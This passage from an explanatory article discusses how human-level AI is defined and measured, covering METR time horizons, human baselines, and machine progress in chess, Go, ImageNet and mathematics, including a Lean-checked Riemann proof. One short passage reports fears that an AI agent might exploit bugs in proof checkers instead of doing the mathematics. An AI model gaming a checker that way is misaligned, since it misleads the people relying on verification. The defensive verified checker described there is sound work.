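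In December 2025 he added a calculation. An image made of three dots, each black or white, has eight possible versions, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways of sorting those versions into "yes" and "no". For an image of a million dots, there are 2 to the power of 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ways. A brain with around 100 trillion connections can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of these ways.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. This seems right, because almost all of those ways of sorting images are patternless, like a list of answers from coin tosses, and nobody will want a mind that can learn them. The calculation shows that people can't do everything, but not that they are narrow at tasks anyone cares about. LeCun's example of the shuffled nerve is stronger evidence of narrowness, because the shuffled world does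 have a pattern and people would still miss it.

Majumdar (2026) argues more formally in *The Relativity of AGI* that "performs at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or time limit. Choosing a representative person wouldn't help much, because that person would also be good only at the kinds of task their surroundings had prepared them for. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition of AGI.

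He is equally critical of the idea that AGI could solve *any* problem. Some problems have no general method of solution. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. AGI is therefore impossible if it has to solve such problems, and if the definition excludes them, its meaning depends entirely on which problems are allowed.

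Majumdar's remedy is to attach four things to every claim: a set of tasks, how often each kind comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, computing and other resources. How often each kind comes up can matter as much as the system's ability. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of legal tasks and 55% of medical ones. It would average 91% if nine in ten tasks were legal and the rest medical, but 75% if they were split evenly.

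This is a good argument against calling a system "human-level" without being more specific, but a weak one against saying that it drafts leases as well as the median property lawyer when both have an hour and the same reference books. That comparison is still sociological, but someone deciding whether to hire a lawyer is asking a sociological question.

Variation between people need not rule out the comparison either. Romero and colleagues propose measuring a task's difficulty by the share of the world's population who could do it. If each level is ten times rarer than the last, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Researchers can then place a machine above most people and below the best without defining a standard human. However, nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on such questions,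 so they use language models to estimate the worldwide share from the groups that have taken the tests.

### The Turing trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries mainly about what the human yardstick encourages people to build. In *The Turing Trap* (2022) he distinguishes automation, in which AI does what a worker does, from augmentation, in which it lets a worker do something new. Both can make a country richer, but workers whose skills a machine can copy lose their bargaining power, while those needed to operate the machine can insist on a share of what it earns. The trap he describes is that people who lose economic power tend to lose political power too, and then cannot change the arrangement.

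He thinks three groups push too hard towards automation. Researchers have treated matching humans as the great goal of the field since Turing. Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the business around a new ability. Governments often tax wages more heavily than capital, which makes a machine look cheaper than a worker even when it is no more productive.

Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating humans is unambitious. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, including herding sheep, making pots and weaving tunics, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pots and tunics, but no vaccines, aeroplanes or telephones. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things that no worker in ancient Greece could have made.

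OpenAI's charter comes close to the goal he warns against, since it defines success as outperforming humans at paid work. We can compare machines with humans without making that the goal, just as a doctor can weigh a patient without recommending that they gain weight. But the worry that the measure will become the goal has some force, because AI developers train and advertise their models to do well on popular tests. If a popular test measures how many jobs a machine can do, developers will probably build machines that do jobs.

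Avoiding imitation may not protect workers. Tractors don't imitate farmhands, and electronic calculators work nothing like the clerks who once did sums for a living, yet both replaced people. The same agent can also augment workers or automate their jobs, depending on who buys it. A lawyer could use Astra to format contracts and take on more clients, while a large firm could use it to employ fewer paralegals. Taxes and labour law probably affect the outcome more than the choice of yardstick does.

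### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to measure intelligence without mentioning people is by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they looked for what informal definitions had in common and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Here an agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. Their formula is:

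$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent, π.
- **μ** is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates it.
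- **Σ** means that the results for all the environments are added together.

The term 2 to the power of minus K(μ) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 5 bits has a weight of 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would get a total of 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, or 0.1125. If the two scores were swapped, the total would be only 0.075. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. The weighting also keeps the total finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

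Humans have no special place on this scale, and a machine could score far higher than they do. But nobody can calculate the score, because knowing K(μ) requires being sure that no shorter program would simulate the environment. Some of the shorter programs will run for a very long time without finishing, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether they ever will. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness built a rough substitute that tests agents on a random sample of small programs, which falls far short of covering all computable environments.

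The formula also depends on an unstated choice of programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program. An environment that takes ten bits in one language might take a thousand in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived language can push an agent's score close to the maximum or the minimum. Majumdar's point therefore applies here too, because a measure of general ability needs some weighting of tasks, and somebody has to choose it. The human yardstick weights tasks by what people do, which is parochial but easy to explain.

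Universal intelligence is still useful for theory because it makes precise the claim that humans are not at the top of the scale, and it lets mathematicians prove things about ideal agents. But it can't help anyone decide whether Astra is more intelligent than a dentist. Legg himself later co-wrote Levels of AGI, which grades machines against skilled adults.

### Thresholds defined by effect

Another approach is to judge a machine by its possible effects. A model reaches OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and that the company had slowed its release to add safety testing. OpenAI could act on the danger without deciding whether Astra was as intelligent as a person.

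The most important threshold for the idea of a turning point is the ability to do AI research, which a system with uneven abilities might reach without being human-level in general. A machine could also match an average adult at everything and still be no use in AI research, because the average adult isn't an AI researcher. Human-level AI in general could therefore be the wrong event to watch for.

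Thresholds defined by effects have to be chosen with care. A company could reach the $100 billion profit figure, for example, through clever pricing. An effect seen only after it happens is also a poor warning, so developers end up testing for the ability beforehand, often by comparing the model with human experts. And each threshold covers only one concern, so a model could put half the country's translators out of work without crossing a laboratory's thresholds for cyberattacks or research ability.

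So the right yardstick depends on the decision. Someone choosing a career needs a comparison with skilled workers in that occupation, including what they cost. A safety team deciding whether to release a model needs thresholds for specific dangers, and a forecaster interested in runaway progress should look first at how well machines can do AI research. The broad human level is most useful for judging whether people will have other work to move to when machines take over their current work, which none of these narrower measures can tell us.

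## How is a machine's ability measured against people's?

Once researchers have chosen which people and tasks to use, they need results from both the people and the machine. A model can take the same test hundreds of times overnight at little cost. People take longer, must be paid, lose concentration and vary widely, so the human results are often the weakest part of the evidence for any claim that a machine has matched them.

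### Human baselines

The most common method is to give people the same test as the machine and report their score as a human baseline. For example, Romero and colleagues put the average expert score at about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A model that scores 85% has beaten that baseline.

The human baseline depends on who is tested. Researchers tend to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or paid online participants. Romero and colleagues complain that these groups come mostly from rich Western countries and are better educated than most of humanity. A model could score below such a group and still do better than most people.

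Pay and time also affect how well people score. Someone who gets a flat fee for a long quiz earns as much by guessing as by thinking. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, offered the people it tested bonuses for speed or success and gave them up to eight hours for a task, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. Bonuses make people try harder, though a bonus for speed may also make them careless.

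A fair rule about tools is harder to find. A doctor at work can look up a dose, and a model has absorbed much of the medical literature in training, so a closed-book test favours the model. But if people may use the internet, some of them will paste the questions into a chatbot, and the researchers will be comparing one model with another.

Wei and colleagues reviewed published human baselines in 2025 and found widespread serious faults, according to Romero and colleagues. Researchers used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and did not report how uncertain the human score was.

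Leaving out the uncertainty in human scores can change the conclusion. Suppose 20 people average 70% on a test, with individual scores typically differing from the average by about 15 points. The true average for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 77%. A model that scores 75% may or may not be better than that true average, but a table that lists only "70%" and "75%" makes the model look clearly better.

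Readers often can't tell how researchers tested people. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of those, only one stated a time limit for the people, and only one gave their screen resolution. Resolution matters because someone who can't read the small print on a chart will fail a question about it, however intelligent they are.

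*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, would fix much of this. Developers who follow it must report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They must also report any differences between the human test and the machine's, or explain why they have no human baseline. Developers could still use a small sample under the standard, but readers would know its size.

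Even a careful human baseline applies to only one test. Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one and have to recruit people again.

### Scales based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues try to avoid this by rating each question instead of each test. If p is the share of the world's people who would answer a question correctly, its difficulty level, L, is:

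$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

The base, B, is the number of times rarer success becomes with each level. The original base was 10, but Romero and colleagues found that the best base varied by ability. It was about 5.1 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, the amount of material someone must get through to answer a question.

| Scale | Base | Level of a question that 1 in 100 people can answer | Share of people who can answer a level 3 question |
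|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.8 | About 1 in 130 |
| Volume | 32 | 1.3 | About 1 in 33,000 |

To get these bases, they had a language model grade questions from existing human tests on 18 kinds of demand, using written descriptions of each grade. They then checked how quickly language models' estimates of the worldwide share of correct answers fell as the grades rose. Without the correction, a model that coped with grade 3 questions in both knowledge and volume might look equally strong in each, even though far fewer people could match it on volume.

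The method didn't work for every ability. The bases for comprehension and spatial reasoning were near 1, meaning that questions with higher grades were hardly any harder for people. The formula fails at exactly 1, because no number of levels would make success any rarer. For social cognition, questions with higher grades appeared easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few hard examples.

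The researchers couldn't check the worldwide estimates directly, so they gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked the models to predict the rate for everyone who had taken the test. They tried this on ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests, and on TIMSS, an international study of schoolchildren's mathematics and science.

On ICAR, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, and their correlation with the true rates was above 0.92 for every model (1 would be a perfect match). On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the correlations were about 0.5 to 0.7.

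One could instead skip the language models and assume that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On ICAR, this gives an average error of 6.8 points, and the models' adjustments removed about half of it. On TIMSS, however, the unadjusted rates correlated better with the true rates (about 0.83) than the language models' estimates did.

Romero and colleagues expect better models and more data to close the gap. But TIMSS seems the more relevant of the two tests, because its errors grew with cultural distance, and estimating for the whole world means including people whose schooling and language differ greatly from the test-takers'. For now, the levels are probably good enough to distinguish a question that one person in ten can answer from one that only one in ten thousand can, but not for finer comparisons.

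### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR avoids the problem of the world's population by comparing machines only with experts, and by measuring difficulty in time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR calculates it in five steps:

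1. **Collect tasks.** The version in use until autumn 2026 had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from a few seconds' work to more than 20 hours', and a program could score each result automatically.
2. **Time people on them.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person's hour and another's four hours make a two-hour task.
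3. **Run the AI.** The model attempts each task about six times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR finds the curve that best describes how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
5. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

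METR uses a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% in a smooth S shape. It plots task length on a logarithmic scale, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and β (beta) determines how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 1, so the chance of success is one half.

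For example, after correcting an error in its calculations, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The same analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, or roughly 0.097 of the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success requires (t/h)^β to equal 1/4, and solving 0.097^β = 1/4 gives a β of about 0.6. A four-hour task is about a third of the 50% horizon, so (t/h)^β is about 0.52 and the predicted chance of success is 1/1.52, or about 66%.

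The 80% horizon is only a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, a gap that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also points out. Few employers would keep an accountant whose work was wrong half the time, so the 80% horizon is more relevant for many purposes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

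The 50% chance is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, had mixed results on another third and always failed at the rest, where running it again would not help.

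A model's "time horizon" measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the model can work by itself, as some readers assume. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each take one.

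### What is wrong with the time horizon

The most important criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge built up over months. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, and accepts that someone who already knew the project would be quicker. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work.

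METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests did. Similarly, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks that employees gave them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

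The writer Ramez Naam tried to estimate the difference from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published, and Faisal (2026) reports his results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. There is good evidence that horizons are shorter on real work, but these ratios depend on how employees chose the tasks and who decided whether the model had succeeded.

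METR also has very few long tasks, so its estimates for strong models are imprecise. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that any estimate above 16 hours from these tasks is unreliable.

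With so little data on long tasks, a model's results on very short ones can change its horizon in odd ways. METR recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's occasional failures at easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

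The choice of tasks matters just as much. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically had about four human attempts at each task, and for 29% of tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. METR found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours might take two.

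These errors make the best models' 50% horizons look too long. The tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, just as the students with the highest marks in one exam tend to have been a little lucky. METR's rough correction would shorten the horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

The way METR handles human failures has the opposite effect. It averages only the successful attempts, so people who gave up or ran out of time don't count, and a hard task can look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. He also found that if METR's times were all too long or all too short by about as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the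 rate at which horizons grew from model to model changed by less than 10% in all his variations, because an error that multiplies every horizon equally leaves the ratios between them the same.

Hours of human work are not a natural unit of difficulty for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that some simple spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, and that AI can quickly finish some tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which the time people needed for a task poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed, both at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically useful tasks.

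Human time is a much better guide for METR's software tasks, but even there the scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people two minutes were about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

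Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system that isn't expressed in hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons from METR's kind of calculation. This suggests that the method ranks systems fairly well by their ability at software tasks, but is less reliable at converting that ability into hours of human work. It is therefore safer to claim that one model is well ahead of another than to claim that either can do twelve hours of an expert's work.

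In November 2026, METR replaced some of this evidence with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which eased the shortage of long tasks by adding much longer ones, along with some open-ended ones. But paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, and most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, according to Faisal. The update therefore relies even more on guesses about how long people would take.

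### Blind comparison by judges

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a legal memo is persuasive or a floor plan would be pleasant to live in. Researchers need people to judge this kind of work. In one of METR's new tasks, models design a test of AI abilities, and METR's researchers decide whether they would use it. So far they never have. Newsroom America reports that METR grades the designs with descriptions such as "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar". These grades can't be converted into hours, and they depend on the standard METR's staff set.

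A blind comparison measures a model's work directly against a person's. OpenAI used this method in GDPval, a 2025 benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals write tasks similar to those in their own jobs and produce the finished work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. The model gets the same instructions and files. A paid judge from the same occupation then picks the better result or calls a tie, without being told which one is the model's.

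Suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons with a professional, ties eight and loses 52. Its developer could report that it won 40% of the time or that it did at least as well as the professional 48% of the time. With 100 comparisons, either figure could easily be off by ten points by chance. A reader therefore needs to know the number of comparisons and how the developer counted ties before concluding that a model at 48% has roughly matched professionals.

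Hiding the source is meant to stop judges from marking work down simply because a machine made it. This doesn't always work, because an experienced judge may recognise a model's habits of phrasing and layout. Judges can also be too easily impressed by neat presentation, especially if finding a mistake would mean redoing hours of calculations. Using several judges for each pair helps with differences of taste, but not with errors they all miss.

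Counting wins also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A contract with one clumsy sentence and a contract that could bankrupt the client each count as a single loss. An employer might reject a model that usually beats the professional but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake.

The Remote Labor Index, which another group of researchers introduced in 2025, also has people compare a machine's work with a professional's, but it uses whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as designing a product or producing an animation. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, which is closer to a real customer's decision than choosing between two documents. This test is also stricter. A model could do most of the work on every project and still get a very low score, because one missing or corrupted file can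 make an otherwise good project unacceptable.

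## How have machines overtaken people at particular skills?

Machines have passed the best people at one skill after another, starting with arithmetic, and for several skills the records are good enough to date each stage. Crossing the human range, which means going from a beginner's level to beyond the best person alive, has taken machines anywhere from about three years to half a century.

### Chess, Go and image recognition

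Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which depend on whom a player has beaten and lost to. If two players have ratings of R_A and R_B, the share of the points that player A can expect to win is:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%, and one rated 400 points above has an expected score of about 91%. Beginners start at about 800 to 1,000. A strong club player is rated about 1,800, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. The world champion Garry Kasparov was rated 2,795 when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997.

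The research group AI Impacts has studied how long machines took to cross the range of human performance at various skills. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the start at 1957, when the first complete chess program played at about a beginner's level. That estimate comes from a diagram with no stated source. By the late 1970s the best programs could compete with strong club players, and in 1983 a machine called Belle earned the US title of master.

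According to AI Impacts, computers overtook the best human chess players in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish rating list, higher than any human rating before or since. By that reckoning, computers took about 49 years to cross the range of human skill. Most people choose Deep Blue's earlier victory as the end point, but one short match doesn't prove that the computer was the better player overall. The 2006 date is approximate too, because programs on the Swedish list mostly play one another, so their ratings aren't strictly comparable with human ones.

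Go was harder for computers because each turn offers far more possible moves. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest. In 2012 the program Zen beat a professional, Takemiya Masaki, but only with a head start of four stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Grace counts 2017 as the year programs surpassed the best humans, so they took more than 30 years to get there from beginner level.

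Machines' overtaking of people at Go looked gradual or sudden depending on which games people were watching. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took 20 years to go from losing to children who gave them a large head start to beating the world's best players, but only six months to go from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol.

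Machines overtook people much faster at image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and in its best-known test a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. When five people tried it for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the median participant was wrong 19% of the time. A neural network called AlexNet cut the machine error rate to 15.3% in 2012. In 2015 another network reached 4.5%, just below the 5.1% of a person who had studied the categories beforehand.

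These human baselines are weak. Five volunteers are a tiny sample, and the 5.1% comes from one person looking at 1,500 pictures, so chance could have moved it by about a percentage point in either direction. The crossing could easily have ended a year earlier or later than 2015, but it was still far shorter than in chess or Go.

| Skill | Beginner | Strong amateur | Best people | Length of crossing |
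|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 or earlier | Late 1970s | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | About 2012 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained adult) | No equivalent | 2015 (trained adult) | About 3 years |

Other games fall between these extremes. AI Impacts found that programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill in English draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft.

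### What the crossing times imply about the human range

Machines took decades to cross the range of human skill in games. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites this as evidence against Yudkowsky and Bostrom's view that the human range is narrow, which implies that a machine should go quickly from the level of a dull person to that of a genius. The paper notes, however, that most of its examples are board games.

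But the length of a crossing also depends on how fast machines improve. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) notes that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time computing power doubles. If computing power doubled every two years, faster hardware would account for roughly 750 to 1,500 of the 2,100 points that programs gained between 1957 and 2006, and better software for the rest. If computing power had grown faster, programs would have crossed the same human range in less time.

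A fairer test compares the time machines spent within the human range with the time they spent below it. In chess, they spent almost no time below it, because a program that could play a whole game was already about as good as a beginner. In image recognition, by contrast, machines took at least 14 years to match an untrained adult and then three more to match a trained one.

Much of this difference probably comes from who is being compared. Someone who learned the rules of chess this morning is a beginner, while an adult who has never seen ImageNet has been recognising objects since infancy. A reader of Grace's article similarly commented that the gap between novice and champion may come mostly from practice. A genius who had never played chess would also start near 800. Machines' slow progress from novice to champion level in chess is therefore weak evidence about how much human brains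 differ, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's argument.

In chess, Go and draughts, machines took a long time to go from playing at all to beating the best people. This is evidence against assuming that once a machine can do a task, it will soon do it better than anyone. But Grace also gave reasons why general AI might overtake people more quickly. She estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points, at least five times what a chess program gains from doubling its hardware. The estimate extrapolates from a modest correlation between brain size and intelligence to brains far larger than people have, so it shows only that the pace in chess need not apply to other kinds of machine.

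### Human and machine teams in chess

For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Kasparov promoted games between such pairs, which he called advanced chess. In 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

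In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Teams of people and programs did better than even the strongest programs playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs using three ordinary computers at once, who finished ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. Their skill was in managing the programs, which meant deciding which lines to search more deeply and comparing the programs' evaluations when these differed.

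This period ended gradually, as chess programs improved until there were very few positions in which a person could tell that the program was wrong. By July 2020 the top program was rated 3,558, while the highest human rating ever was 2,882. If the two scales were comparable, the Elo formula would predict that the person scores about 2% of the points. A player that far behind who overrules the program will usually choose a worse move.

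By the late 2010s people seemed to add little or nothing to a program's play at normal speeds, though there had been too few freestyle tournaments to date the change exactly. Correspondence players, who have days for each move and may use programs, still compete, but nearly all their top games are draws, so it is hard to tell whether the people contribute much. The partnership was therefore useful for between one and two decades. That period could be much shorter for a skill at which machines improve faster.

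### Mathematics, from the Olympiad to open problems

Mathematics is the most complete recent example, and machines overtook people there much faster than in chess. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that only a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students attempt six problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of them, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while students get four and a half hours for three problems. In 2025 several models solved five of the six. Those from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard, reading the problems in ordinary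 English and keeping to the students' time limit.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so solving them didn't necessarily mean that models could answer open research questions.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, came closer to research mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. Less than two years later, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier. But most FrontierMath answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check, so a model could answer correctly without a complete proof. Epoch AI has since added a set of meaningful research problems that nobody had solved.

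By then models were already solving such problems. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly the same distance apart. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results. The computing to find them would have cost its customers about $2,000, according to a company statement quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge.

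On October 6, OpenAI published a far larger set of results, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted, none of which mathematicians had solved before. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for new mathematics.

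The model seemed to do more than search through possibilities. The mathematician Roman Sauer found that its solutions to two largely unrelated problems used an unusual technique he had developed for replacing one kind of geometric object with another. People hadn't thought to try the technique on these problems, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

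### Counting the solved problems

Companies choose which successes to announce, so djbinder looked for a more systematic measure. He ranked open problems by how often mathematics papers mention them, then counted how many had been resolved and when. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

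One advantage of ranking problems by mentions is that no AI company chose the list. But the ranking favours famous problems, which the companies had the most reason to attempt, so the count may exaggerate progress across mathematics. Lists of obscure problems can make old solutions look new. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without the site's owner knowing. This error is much less likely with the 100 most-discussed problems.

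djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. The proportion in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth (78 of 372).

### The Riemann hypothesis

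The most famous of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which can be divided only by themselves and one. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, but irregularly. Riemann found that the irregularity depends on where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of these points lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregular the primes can be.

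On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there was no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

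Nobody could read that much in a day, but mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** The proof uses a formal version of the hypothesis that experts had already examined.
2. **The code works.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that it does not prove some easier statement that looks similar.
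4. **Every step is valid.** Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

The last check was more demanding than it would have been a year earlier. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He therefore wrote a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false result. It was one of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof.

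The best-known result of the year came from a person and a machine working together, much as the best chess did around 2005. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The chess partnership did not last, and it is uncertain whether results like Alpöge's will still need a mathematician in a few years.

### Solving problems and understanding them

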